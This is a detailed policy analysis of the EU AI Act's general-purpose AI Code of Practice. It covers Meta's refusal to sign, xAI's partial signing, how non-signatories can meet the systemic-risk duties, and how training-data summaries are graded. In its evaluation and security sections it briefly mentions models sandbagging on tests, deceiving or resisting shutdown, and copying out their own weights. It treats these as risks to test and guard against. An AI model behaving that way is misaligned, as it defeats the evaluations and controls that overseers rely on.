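Signing is also voluntary. The chairs who led the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter described it as specifying "a way of complying", in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's site. A company can promise more than the law requires, and inviting it to do so is lawful. So even where Kaplan is right that the Code goes beyond the Act's scope, he has given a reason for Meta not to sign but hasn't shown that Europe has exceeded its own law.

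### Whether the Code binds companies that refuse it

The reply that the Code is voluntary works only if a company can really decline to follow it. Suppose that Meta does not publish a summary of its framework for a new model because the Act does not require one. The Commission expects Meta to explain how its measures ensure compliance, and suggests comparing them with the Code. That comparison shows the missing summary as a gap, so Meta has to justify not doing something that no legislature required. If the AI Office is unpersuaded, it can ask for more information, and the Commission can impose fines. Meta might well decide that publishing the summary is easier than arguing. It would then be following the Code without the benefits of signing it.

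On this view, the Code works like legislation, although independent experts wrote it and no parliament passed it. It would also be hard to challenge in court, because neither the Code nor the Commission's finding that it is adequate is a decision against Meta. Meta would probably have to wait for an order or a fine and contest that. Bertuzzi reported that the US administration went further in August 2025, accusing the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

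This argument is much better than anything in Kaplan's post, and it is partly right, though how far depends on the measure. Where the Act uses a word of degree, such as "adequate" or "state of the art", the signatories' practice will help set the standard for everyone. The Code has real force there, although the same industry practice would matter even without the Code.

The Code has much less force over Meta where the Act contains no corresponding duty. If asked why it has not published a summary, Meta can answer in a paragraph that Article 55 does not require publication and that the AI Office has the full document. The Commission could fine Meta only for breaching the Act, not the Code, and would have to identify the provision breached. Because the gap analysis is only a suggestion, Meta may organise its explanation around the Act's articles instead.

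Because it refused to sign, Meta has to explain how it complies with the Act. This requires staff time and legal fees, and it probably makes a cautious company more likely to follow the Code on minor points that aren't worth arguing over. Meta can afford the lawyers, but a small developer would face more pressure to conform, and Kaplan's complaint would be more convincing coming from one.

### Critics on the other side, and companies that signed with doubts

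Meta called the Code too strict, but others thought that companies had persuaded the drafters to weaken it. In April 2025, the lobbying watchdogs Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that the big model developers had been given privileged access to the process. Several members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act protested after the third draft moved large-scale discrimination from the risks that every signatory must assess to a list of risks to consider. Like Meta, they warned of legal uncertainty, but their concern was that the Code was narrowing the law.

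More recent criticism concerns verification. In November 2026 three civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote to EU leaders with the support of two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. According to Uuk's summary of the letter, the most demanding duties rely on providers' own declarations, and the EU needs the capacity to check them. The groups still want the Commission to enforce the Code fully.

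Complaints from both sides make it hard to believe that the Code simply piles new burdens on companies, though they do not prove that the drafters found the right balance. According to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said when the Code came out that AI stakeholders had helped design it and that it was "aligned with their needs", which is the sort of remark the watchdogs had in mind.

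Google signed the code despite having objections similar to Meta's. Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* reports that it voiced concern about innovation when signing. In his announcement, Walker wrote that the final text was better than the early drafts, but he still worried about departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets. Google evidently judged that it could tolerate these problems more easily as a signatory.

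Other companies gave more practical reasons. OpenAI saw the Code as a workable way to meet the EU's rules and expand in Europe, according to The Decoder. Before Microsoft signed, its president, Brad Smith, said he welcomed the AI Office's direct engagement with industry, according to a Reuters report reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta warns that EU code could stifle AI innovation*.

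Commercial interest probably explains part of the difference. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI sell AI services to European businesses, whose lawyers prefer suppliers on the Commission's list of signatories. In July 2025 Meta was giving its models away and relied on advertising for revenue, so it had fewer such customers to reassure.

### Meta's position in late 2026

Meta does not appear to have changed its mind, or to have said which clauses it objects to. It was still not on the Commission's list in September 2026, and Kaplan's remarks from February and July 2025 remain its fullest public explanation.

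Meta's business has changed more than its position on the Code. Developers can now access Muse Wonder through a Meta service, and the model is to power the paid tier of the Muse agent, as Constantin reports. Meta therefore has more customers who might care whether the Commission trusts it, and it has less reason to object to hurdles for open models now that its flagship is closed. The Code has no closing date for signatures, so Meta could still sign all or part of it. Until then, Meta needs its own evidence that it meets every duty, including the systemic-risk duties for any Muse model that reaches the threshold.

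## Meeting the systemic-risk duties by other means

A provider that has not signed the Safety and Security chapter needs its own way of meeting each of the four duties in Article 55(1). This applies to Meta but not to xAI, which has signed it.

The chapter is still the best guide to what the AI Office will look for. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls it the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models.

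A recital in the chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, leaves some room for other methods. In it, signatories recognise that a provider may advance the state of the art by reaching "equal or superior safety or security outcomes" through more efficient alternative means. The recital does not bind the AI Office when it assesses a non-signatory, but it would make rejecting the provider's methods harder to defend if the results were as good.

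### Evaluating the model

Under Article 55(1)(a), a provider must evaluate its model "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". It must also carry out and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to get harmful behaviour out of the model or break its safeguards. The "standardised" requirement is hard to apply because no harmonised standard exists and the best tests for dangerous capabilities are often new. Annex XI, which lists the contents of the technical documentation, allows results from public protocols or from other methods. A provider can therefore probably use its own test if it documents the method well enough for others to repeat it.

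The chapter requires evaluations to be reproducible and to have internal and external validity. Internal validity means the result is accurate in the test setting, which requires test questions that were not in the training data and enough trials. External validity means the result is a fair guide to how the model behaves outside it.

Signatories must also make a serious effort to bring out what the model can do, which the chapter calls elicitation. They have to match the effort a realistic attacker would make and the tools customers are likely to connect. Suppose a model breaks into a test network in 10 per cent of single attempts. An attacker who can make 20 independent attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 per cent. A provider that reported only the 10 per cent would mislead the AI Office, even though the figure is accurate. Test results are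 also misleading if the model refuses to take part or deliberately performs badly, the latter of which researchers call sandbagging.

Good elicitation takes time and access. The chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, and it has signatories give testers the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, where appropriate. A non-signatory could defend a shorter period for a test it has already run on several earlier models. Defending a test of the public version alone would be harder, because a refusal by that version doesn't show what the model could do once someone removed its safeguards.

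The biggest choice for a non-signatory is whether to use outside evaluators. The Act allows internal testing, so a provider can use its own staff and compensate for their lack of independence. For example, it could set the pass marks before seeing any results, keep the testers outside the product team, and give the AI Office the code to rerun the tests. ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* criticises the Code's exceptions to external evaluation, partly because similar models can pose different risks depending on who uses them and how. But the exceptions help non-signatories, because the AI Office can hardly treat outside testing as indispensable when the Code does not.

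The provider should keep its test plans, elicitation methods, scores, human baselines and logs as evidence. Signatories' reports include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. A non-signatory could do the same with very little effort, and random selection would stop it from showing the regulator only its best examples.

A non-signatory is most likely to fall short on testing after release. The chapter requires signatories to give outside evaluators free access to their most capable models on the market, except models similar to ones already judged safe. Signatories may delay publication of the findings by at most 30 business days in normal circumstances. Article 55 does not mention such access, but recital 111 of the Act, printed in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, acknowledges that people may understand a model's full capabilities better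 once it is on the market. A provider that stopped evaluating its model on release day would struggle to justify stopping there. Publishing the weights solves part of the problem, because outsiders can then test the model without asking, and the Code's chapter accepts publication as one way of giving access.

### Assessing and mitigating risk

Article 55(1)(b) requires providers to assess and mitigate "possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources", whether the risks come from the model's development, release or use. The Act does not prescribe a method or specify how much risk may remain after mitigation.

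The chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess.

| Specified risk | What it covers | Evidence a non-signatory could offer |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Making such attacks much easier to carry out, or much more damaging | Trials comparing what people achieve with and without the model |
| Loss of control | Humans losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model reliably | Tests for deception, sabotage and resistance to shutdown |
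| Cyber offence | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks | Attempts to find and exploit flaws in realistic networks |
| Harmful manipulation | Distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers | Persuasion experiments over long conversations |

Signatories must also look for risks in the categories listed in the Act's definition of systemic risk, such as public health and fundamental rights. That definition applies to non-signatories too, so one that tests only for the four risks in the table has probably not done enough. Unlike a signatory, a non-signatory can leave out one of the four if it can show that its model does not pose that risk. For instance, the developer of a model that only generates images might argue that the model gives no useful help with nerve agents. The developer of a frontier language model would find it difficult to leave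 out any of the four.

For each specified risk, a signatory sets tiers, which are measurable levels of capability. At least one tier must be above what the model can currently do. A cyber tier might begin when a model can break into a well-defended company network without human help. The signatory then decides whether the risk is acceptable, adding a safety margin in case tests underestimate the model or safeguards fail. If the risk is not acceptable, the signatory must add safeguards, restrict the model or withhold it, and repeat the assessment before going ahead.

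ALLAI objects that commercial companies set these tiers themselves, and argues that no systemic risk is acceptable. Its concern about self-interest is sound, but its claim that no risk is acceptable is harder to reconcile with the Act, which requires providers to "mitigate" systemic risks rather than eliminate them all.

Martino Lena (2026) makes a related criticism in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*. Companies decide what "safe" means, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing, and in her view nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. Her claim is too strong for signatories, because they must justify their acceptance criteria to the AI Office and keep track of key decisions. It is much more accurate for companies outside the Code,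 since Article 55 contains no such requirement. A non-signatory could benefit from disclosing these choices voluntarily.

A provider could replace tiers with a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough for a particular use. For a biological risk, the case might be that the model cannot give a novice the missing steps. If tests contradicted that, the provider would have to argue that its filters reliably block the relevant answers. A safety case can address the details of one model better than a general scale can, but the provider can write it after deciding to release. To guard against this, the provider should state beforehand what result would change its mind.

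A provider could also argue that its new model adds little risk because rivals already offer the same capabilities. The chapter accepts a version of this argument for "similarly safe or safer" models, but only if the signatory has detailed knowledge of the older model and the new one scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from immaterial differences. Meta could compare one Muse model with another this way, but it could not see enough of a closed model from OpenAI. Non-signatories are free to make the comparison without meeting these conditions. However, the AI Office has good reason to resist the argument, because if every developer used it, each model could be only slightly riskier than the last while the total risk kept growing.

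Article 55 contains no express rule against releasing a model whose risks remain too high, but its duty to mitigate has no exception for risks that are expensive to reduce. If no safeguard works well enough, a non-signatory may be able to comply only by holding the model back. The best evidence of compliance is a dated record of the release decision that states who made it, what risk remained and what would reverse the decision.

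A non-signatory might also argue that the duty applies only after release. The article *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), from the Chinese business news site Huxiu, notes that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A company could therefore argue that Article 55 doesn't cover a dangerous model it never releases. The argument is much weaker for a model the company plans to release. Article 55(1)(b) expressly includes risks from development, and the provider needs its evidence on the day of release, so it must start the assessment while it is still building the model.

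### Reporting serious incidents

Article 55(1)(c) requires a provider to "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. The report goes to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities. The Code's Safety and Security chapter sets fixed deadlines for meeting the "without undue delay" requirement.

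| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Deadline for a signatory's first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion of a causal link is enough to require a report. The first report covers the basic facts and the signatory's response, and the root-cause analysis can follow. While the incident is unresolved, the signatory sends an update at least every four weeks. It sends a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident and keeps its documentation for at least five years.

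A provider outside the Code could use a simpler system, such as sending a short notice within 72 hours of any suspected serious incident. EU data protection law sets the same limit for reporting breaches of personal data. With a single deadline, nobody has to classify the incident before reporting it. The notice would come a day later than the Code allows for critical infrastructure incidents, but much earlier than it requires after a death. The provider could set a shorter limit for infrastructure incidents alone to make up for the lost day.

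It is harder to say what counts as a serious incident. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the Act's definition, an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that leads to one of several listed harms, and notes that the industry has criticised its vague terms. The definition refers to systems, but Article 55 applies to models, so a provider has to trace the harm through whatever product contained its model. The European Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), does not resolve this because it leaves out incidents with systemic-risk models. Signing the Code would not remove all the doubt, since Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025), a law firm's briefing, lists the reporting criteria among the questions that the Code leaves open.

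The definition also does not match the Code's table. It lists death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental-rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment, but not cybersecurity breaches. If thieves copied a model's weights but had not yet used them, a signatory would have five days to report the theft, while a non-signatory could argue that no serious incident had occurred. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, but that the Act may not require reports of future incidents.

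Meta would be unwise to rely on this gap. A theft of weights is also relevant to the duties to mitigate risk and protect the model, so the AI Office would want to know about it. A company that did not report a theft because of a definitional point would find it harder to persuade the regulator on other matters. Under the chapter, a signatory's report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and a non-signatory could state the same reservation in its own report.

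To show that it reported an incident without undue delay, a provider needs a log of when the first warning arrived, when staff connected it to the model, and when they told the AI Office. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that this information is easily lost or overwritten before anybody realises an incident has happened, so the provider has to start tracking it before then. The Commission has a template for reporting incidents involving systemic-risk models, and a non-signatory can use it without accepting the Code's deadlines.

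Open-weight developers are likely to have the most trouble here because they cannot see how people use downloaded copies. They can offer a public reporting address, watch incident databases and software repositories, and arrange for companies that build on their models to pass on complaints. The chapter suggests similar methods. These methods will miss some incidents, but a provider that searched in the obvious places can at least explain why it did not learn of an incident sooner.

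### Protecting the model and its infrastructure

Article 55(1)(d) requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The main concern is that someone will copy the weights, remove the safeguards and run the model where the provider cannot monitor it.

A signatory first sets a Security Goal, which identifies the attackers that its defences should stop. The chapter describes one as a group comparable to ten experienced professionals, with several months, up to €1 million and its own attack infrastructure, but no existing access to the company. The attackers also include insiders, among them AI models that might copy out their own weights. The chapter does not name hostile states, but a signatory must consider "other expected threat actors", and a developer of a frontier model would struggle to argue that it did not expect attacks by states.

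The required security measures are mostly standard practice in high-security companies. A signatory keeps a register of every device that holds unreleased weights, encrypts the files and checks at least every six months who has access. It runs background checks on staff who could reach the weights, isolates models from the wider network and has testers attack its defences. It can phase these measures in as a model becomes more capable.

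The cybersecurity duty is probably the easiest to meet by other means, because the Code's Safety and Security chapter states an objective for each security measure and lets signatories substitute another measure that achieves it. A non-signatory can make the same kind of argument, which would be familiar to the AI Office. For example, a provider that doesn't encrypt weights in a particular cluster could show that the cluster has no outside connection and that two people must approve every transfer.

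Policies alone are poor evidence that security measures work. Results from attack exercises, outside security reviews and records of how quickly the company fixed each flaw would be much stronger. A certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, would help if it covered the clusters that train and store the model, but some certificates cover only part of a company. A provider that rents its data centres also needs evidence from the owner, since the duty extends to physical infrastructure.

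Besides ending the security commitment once a model's weights are public, the chapter exempts a signatory if a more capable model is already available for download. The Act contains neither exception. An open-weight developer outside the Code can fairly argue that "adequate" protection against theft is now no protection at all, but some of the duty survives:

- The developer must protect the weights until the moment of publication. If thieves take them a week earlier, it loses the chance to add safeguards or cancel the release.
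- It must still secure any version that it has not published, such as a more capable one or one without safeguards.
- If it also runs the model as a paid service, it has to protect those servers. It should protect the official download too, so that nobody can replace it with a tampered copy.

Publishing a model also makes the duty to mitigate risk harder to meet. A provider that saves effort on security by publishing should expect to use some of it to show that the model is safe without its safeguards.

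### What belongs in the Framework and the Model Report

The Code requires signatories to record most of this work in their Framework, which covers all their models, and in a Model Report for each model. For example, the Framework would set the cyber tiers, and the Model Report would show which tier a new model had reached and why the company still considered it safe to release.

A signatory must complete its Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model meets the systemic-risk threshold, and at least two weeks before releasing that model. It sends the AI Office a copy within five business days. The signatory reviews the Framework at least every 12 months, checking whether it is good enough and whether the company has followed it. The Model Report is due by the day of release, although a signatory acting in good faith can send an interim version by then and the rest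 within 15 business days. The signatory normally updates the report every six months for its most capable models.

The Act does not mention either document. It does require some of the same information through Annex XI.

| Content of the Code's documents | Does Annex XI require it? |
|---|---|
| The model's architecture, training method and training data | Yes |
| Evaluation methods and results | Yes, in detail |
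| Adversarial testing, fine-tuning and alignment | Yes, where applicable |
| How the model connects to other software in a system | Yes, where applicable |
| Why the remaining risk is acceptable | No |
| Risk tiers, and forecasts of when models will reach them | No |
| The Security Goal and the measures that support it | No |
| Plans for developing the model over the next six months | No |

A non-signatory can leave out the forecasts and six-month plans with little legal risk, because no duty in Article 55 depends on them. It would be a mistake to leave out the security measures or the reasons why the remaining risk is tolerable. Annex XI does not list these, but without them the provider could hardly show that it had met its duties on risk and cybersecurity.

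A provider has to supply the Annex XI documentation when the AI Office requests it, while a signatory sends its Model Report without being asked. The contents overlap so much that a non-signatory may find it simplest to write one document covering both. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a template framework in August 2025 and placed it in the public domain. In a revised version from November 2025, METR marked the parts that come from the Act or from the Code's detailed list of contents. A company could start from that template and cut what it does not need, though METR warned that the August version might not fully comply with the Code.

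### Who is responsible inside the company

The European Commission's October 2026 report on Commitment 8 focuses on how signatories divide responsibility for systemic risk, because that part needed the most clarification. Signatories must describe this division in their Frameworks.

In the arrangement the chapter presumes to be sufficient, a board committee oversees the work. The executives who run research or products are responsible for the risks those activities create. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them but may not run research or products. An internal auditor, or someone in a similar role, checks whether the system works and reports to the board.

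The report compares the commitment with good practice in other safety-critical industries. It also applies two general principles of EU law. Proportionality means that the arrangements should suit the provider and its risks, so a company with one model would not need the same structure as Google. *Effet utile* means reading a rule so that it has practical effect. Appointing a risk officer without providing staff, computing power or access to test results would therefore not be enough. The chapter separately requires signatories to provide all of these.

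Article 55 doesn't prescribe who must manage systemic risk within a company, so a non-signatory may allocate responsibilities differently from the Code. But the principle of *effet utile*, that EU law should be interpreted so that it achieves its purpose, applies to the Act as well as to the Code. If an executive whose bonus depends on a launch can overrule the safety assessment, the AI Office may reasonably doubt that the company has really assessed the risk. Useful evidence would be minutes of a meeting in which somebody challenged a release, and a record of how the company responded. A provider that has never delayed or changed a release because of its risk assessment should be ready to explain why.

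### How far other frameworks can substitute

Companies that haven't signed the Code usually already have safety documents that they wrote for their own purposes or for another authority. Some of these are good evidence, but none covers all four duties.

| Substitute | Evaluation | Risk assessment and mitigation | Incidents | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The provider's own safety framework | Mostly, with test records | Partly, depending on the risks it includes | Often too general | Partly |
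| Documents for California's SB 53 | Partly | Partly | Little | Partly |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Little | Management process only | Management process only | Little |
| The NIST framework | Methods only | Management process and some risks | Little | Little |

A company's own framework is the best of these. ALLAI complains that the Code largely formalises existing policies at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If that is right, a well-designed company framework should already resemble what the AI Office expects. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025) matches leading companies' public documents to each of the chapter's measures. It is a good starting point, although it uses the Code's third draft and shows what companies had published, which may differ from what they did.

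*From Code to Compliance* (Prović, 2025) finds that the Code supplements such policies with risk thresholds fixed in advance, deadlines, templates and a formal structure, so these are the places to look for gaps. The company also has to show that it followed its framework for the model in question, because the framework describes only what the company intends to do. Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, reports that even OpenAI, a signatory, published an explanation shortly before enforcement began of how its practices align with the Code. Meta would have to compare its framework with the Act in the same way.

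SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report on the risks of each new frontier model when they deploy it. Those documents can help a provider show that it meets the EU duty on evaluation, and the duty on cybersecurity if they describe how it protects unreleased weights. Huxiu notes that the law counts computation used in retraining. It also notes that the main disclosure duties in US state laws still depend on deployment, so the documents should exist by about the time the EU needs them.

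SB 53 is narrower than the Act, however. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold, so some models with systemic risk in Europe have no Californian documents. It also concentrates on catastrophes, meaning single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but a slow campaign of political manipulation or large-scale discrimination would probably not qualify. Developers generally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to a Californian office. If the incident shut down a power grid, sending the AI Office a copy of that report two weeks later would be too late.

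ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. An auditor can certify that a company has policies, assigns responsibilities and reviews its risks. Certification would support the evidence on internal organisation, and the Code's recitals let signatories rely on international standards where these cover the chapter's contents. But the certificate alone is almost worthless as evidence for the evaluation duty, because a company could hold it without ever having tested whether its model can help somebody build a weapon. The standard has no list of dangerous capabilities and does not set a level at which a developer should stop a release.

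The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, is voluntary guidance with no certificate. It organises the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk, a sensible order for a provider's own assessment. Prović counts it among the international frameworks that share the Code's main ideas but leave more room for interpretation. Its 2024 supplement on generative AI is more useful here because it lists twelve risks, including help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and damage to the integrity of information. Loss of control is not a separate item, so a provider using the list as a checklist would have to add that risk and design the tests itself.

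## Documentation and copyright duties outside the Code

Because xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties in Article 53, as the European Commission notes on its page of signatories.

xAI gave its reasons in a post on X, quoted in The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). It supported AI safety, but it called other requirements in the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an "over-reach". It named no particular provision. Part of this complaint is about the Act itself, and leaving out two chapters spared xAI only what those chapters add.

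| Document | Fixed for every provider | Added by the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | The contents listed in Annex XI, for the authorities on request | A standard form, quality checks and storage for ten years |
| Information for companies that build on the model | The contents listed in Annex XII | A public contact and a 14-day limit for answers |
| Copyright policy | A policy for complying with EU copyright law, including opt-outs | A single document, crawler rules, safeguards on output and a complaint procedure |
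| Public summary of training content | The AI Office's template | Nothing |

### Technical documentation

*Annex XI* of the EU AI Act sets the minimum contents of the technical documentation. A provider describes the model's intended tasks, architecture, number of parameters and licence, and explains how it trained the model and why it made the main design choices. It records where the data came from, how it selected and cleaned the data, and how it checked for unsuitable sources and bias. It also reports the computation and energy used in training, and may estimate the energy from the computation if it has no measurement.

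The part of Annex XI on evaluations and adversarial testing applies only to models with systemic risk. The Safety and Security chapter covers that part, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*. xAI can therefore rely on the Code for that part of the annex but needs another way to show compliance with the rest.

The simplest solution would be to fill in the Code's form anyway. The form is public, and nothing in the Act reserves it for signatories. If xAI prefers its own format, it could add a table showing where its documentation covers each item in Annex XI.

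Signatories get a clearer procedure for document requests. Under the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, national authorities request documents through the AI Office and state the legal basis and purpose of each request. Article 53 mentions both the AI Office and the national authorities, so a national authority might approach xAI directly. This is unlikely to happen often, because the AI Office is responsible for supervising model providers.

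Companies that build on a model receive a different set of information, listed in *Annex XII*. It includes the maximum input length, the acceptable use policy and how the model can interact with other software. It also includes the architecture and number of parameters, which developers of closed models often keep secret. Article 53(1)(b) protects trade secrets, so xAI has some basis for withholding those two items from a customer, but not from the AI Office, which must keep what it receives confidential.

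How long a non-signatory must keep its documentation depends partly on where it is based. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) names an authorised representative in Tallinn, who must keep a copy of the documentation for ten years under Article 54. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for its Muse Spark model, names Meta's Irish subsidiary as the provider. If that is correct, Meta would not need a representative, and the ten-year rule would not apply to it.

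Constantin reported that, as of September 2026, Meta still planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. If that model carries systemic risk, the open-source exemption will not apply and Meta will have to provide both sets of documents. According to Paul, Weiss, a smaller model qualifies for the exemption only if its licence requires no payment and does not restrict use, although the licence can require users to credit the developer.

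### A copyright policy

EU law allows text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of content, without the rights holder's permission. This exception applies only if the company has lawful access to the works and the rights holder has not opted out. Under Article 53(1)(c), a provider's copyright policy must cover finding and respecting those opt-outs, including with state-of-the-art technology.

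The Copyright chapter, published by the European Commission, turns the Act's copyright duty into specific measures, and not signing it does not free xAI from all of them. The commitment not to circumvent paywalls mostly repeats existing copyright law. The Act does not mention robots.txt, but any reasonable policy would have to cover it, because so many websites use it that a crawler that ignored it would miss a large number of opt-outs.

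It is less clear which other opt-out signals count, such as metadata attached to a photograph. Signatories promise to respect those that a standards body has adopted, or that are widely used and generally agreed. In December 2025 the Commission began consulting on which signals to recognise, according to SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights* (2025). The consultation is meant to support the Act's copyright duty as well as the Code, so xAI would find the result hard to disregard.

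The Act does not require a contact point or complaint procedure for rights holders, so xAI can leave out both. It would gain little by doing so, because a rights holder who gets no answer from xAI can still write to the AI Office or go to court.

Article 53 does not require a provider to publish its copyright policy, and the Code only encourages signatories to publish a summary. The best public evidence of what xAI does is therefore its training summary, which has a section on opt-outs. In the version of 8 July 2026, xAI wrote that it respects opt-out signals, but its only example was X users who have opted out of training, which doesn't help a newspaper that wants to keep its articles out of Grok.

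SpacexAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), as revised on 12 August, uses the company's new legal name and also covers Grok 4.6. It adds that the company respects instructions not to use web content to train its generative models. It still names no protocol, not even robots.txt, although the template calls for the provider to list those it honours. The new sentence could also be read as covering only instructions about this company's models, and not a publisher's general opt-out from text and data mining. The company could clarify both points in a few lines.

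The August version also contains a real example of an alternative to the Code. Signatories keep their crawlers off websites that courts or public authorities in the EU or the European Economic Area have recognised as persistent commercial infringers. SpacexAI instead uses a list of piracy markets from the US Trade Representative "as a signal" when deciding what to exclude. This is weaker because a site that a German court has ruled against may not be on the US list, and because the company remains free to crawl sites that are on it. Although the Act does not mention piracy sites, the company still needs lawful access to the works it copies, which would be difficult to establish for a site that a European court has found to be infringing.

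### The public summary of training content

Clifford Chance's *Copyright compliance under the EU AI Act for GPAI model providers* (2025) points out that the template for the training summary, unlike the Code, is mandatory. Providers have almost no room to show compliance by alternative means, which Article 53(4) allows in principle, because the duty is to publish a summary "according to a template provided by the AI Office". The chapters that xAI refused to sign don't cover the summary, so Google, which signed them, has to fill in the same template as xAI.

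The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) asks for different amounts of detail depending on the source:

- For public datasets, the provider names and links to each large one, meaning one that makes up more than 3 per cent of the public data of its kind, such as text or images.
- For data licensed from rights holders, it only has to say that licences exist and what kinds of content they cover.
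- For data from its own crawlers, it gives the crawlers' names and behaviour, the period of collection and the top 10 per cent of domain names by amount of content. Small companies list the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.
- For user data and synthetic data, it names the services and AI models that the data came from.

The provider also describes how it respects opt-outs and removes illegal content, and states whether it has signed the Code. It must publish the summary on its website by the day the model reaches the EU market. If it trains the model further on new data, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. The AI Office can check whether the provider has filled in the template correctly, but will not check individual works. Fines here are also capped at 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

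The list of domains is the most demanding item. A company that trained on pages from 5 million domains would have to name 500,000 of them, which is presumably why the template suggests a downloadable file. xAI names only X and otherwise describes types of website, such as educational repositories and government resources. This is very unlikely to be enough, because the template tells providers to list the names and gives "example.com" as the format. xAI has one argument for its approach, which is that the notice calls the item a summary in "narrative form".

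Even a correct summary leaves out a lot. In *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, Maynard compared 11 models in July 2026 and found that six reported more than 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of text, the highest band on the form. The six included Grok 4.5 and an open model with only three billion parameters, so readers can learn little from the bands about how much more data one company used than another. Meta's Muse Spark is also in the dataset, and Meta ticked "No" for signing the Code, although Maynard describes xAI as the first provider in the dataset to publish a summary without signing.

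### How the summaries compare

Blankvoort and Pandit (2026) noted in March that the Commission had not explained how to judge whether a summary is good enough, and that none of the major providers had yet published one. They work at the AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin that now grades the summaries.

*Methodology* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) divides the template into 242 questions, such as whether the provider gives a contact address. The answers produce a transparency score, which covers clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, and a usefulness score, which covers how easily people can find and understand the information. Each question has a weight from 1 to 25. If a section had only two questions, weighted 25 and 1, a provider that answered just the minor one would score 1/26, or about 4 per cent. A score of 95 per cent earns an A+,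 and one between 50 and 60 per cent earns a C, which the paper calls "marginal".

The researchers chose the weights themselves and assume that an answer is true unless something in the summary contradicts it. The grades therefore measure how well a company filled in the form, and a company could get a good grade by carefully filling it in with false information. The grades are not legal findings, though the researchers think a poor summary may breach the Act.

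AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) covers the summaries found by 7 August, five days after enforcement began. The researchers found 39, graded 38 of them, and believed another 20 models should have had one. Most summaries earned a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. Many were hard to find. Providers often cited Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without giving the version, so nobody could tell which pages they had used. No provider had listed the websites it crawled, so every signatory shared xAI's most obvious omission.

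By 2 December the number of summaries had risen to 80, according to AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, and 64 of them had grades. The table shows one model from each of eight developers.

| Developer and model | Signed the Code? | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | Yes | C+ | C |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Yes | C+ | D+ |
| Mistral AI, Mistral Large 3 | Yes | C | C |
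| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 | Yes | C | D+ |
| xAI, Grok 4.5 | One chapter | C | C |
| Meta, Muse Spark | No | C | D+ |
| Tencent, Hy3 | No | C+ | C |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V4 | No | D+ | D+ |

Signing the Code makes little visible difference to the grades, as one would expect, since the Code does not cover the summary. Openness seems to matter more. Pleias, which signed the Code, and the Swiss AI Initiative, which did not, both publish open models and have some of the best grades. Microsoft signed the whole Code, but its Phi-4 has the worst grades, a D and an F.

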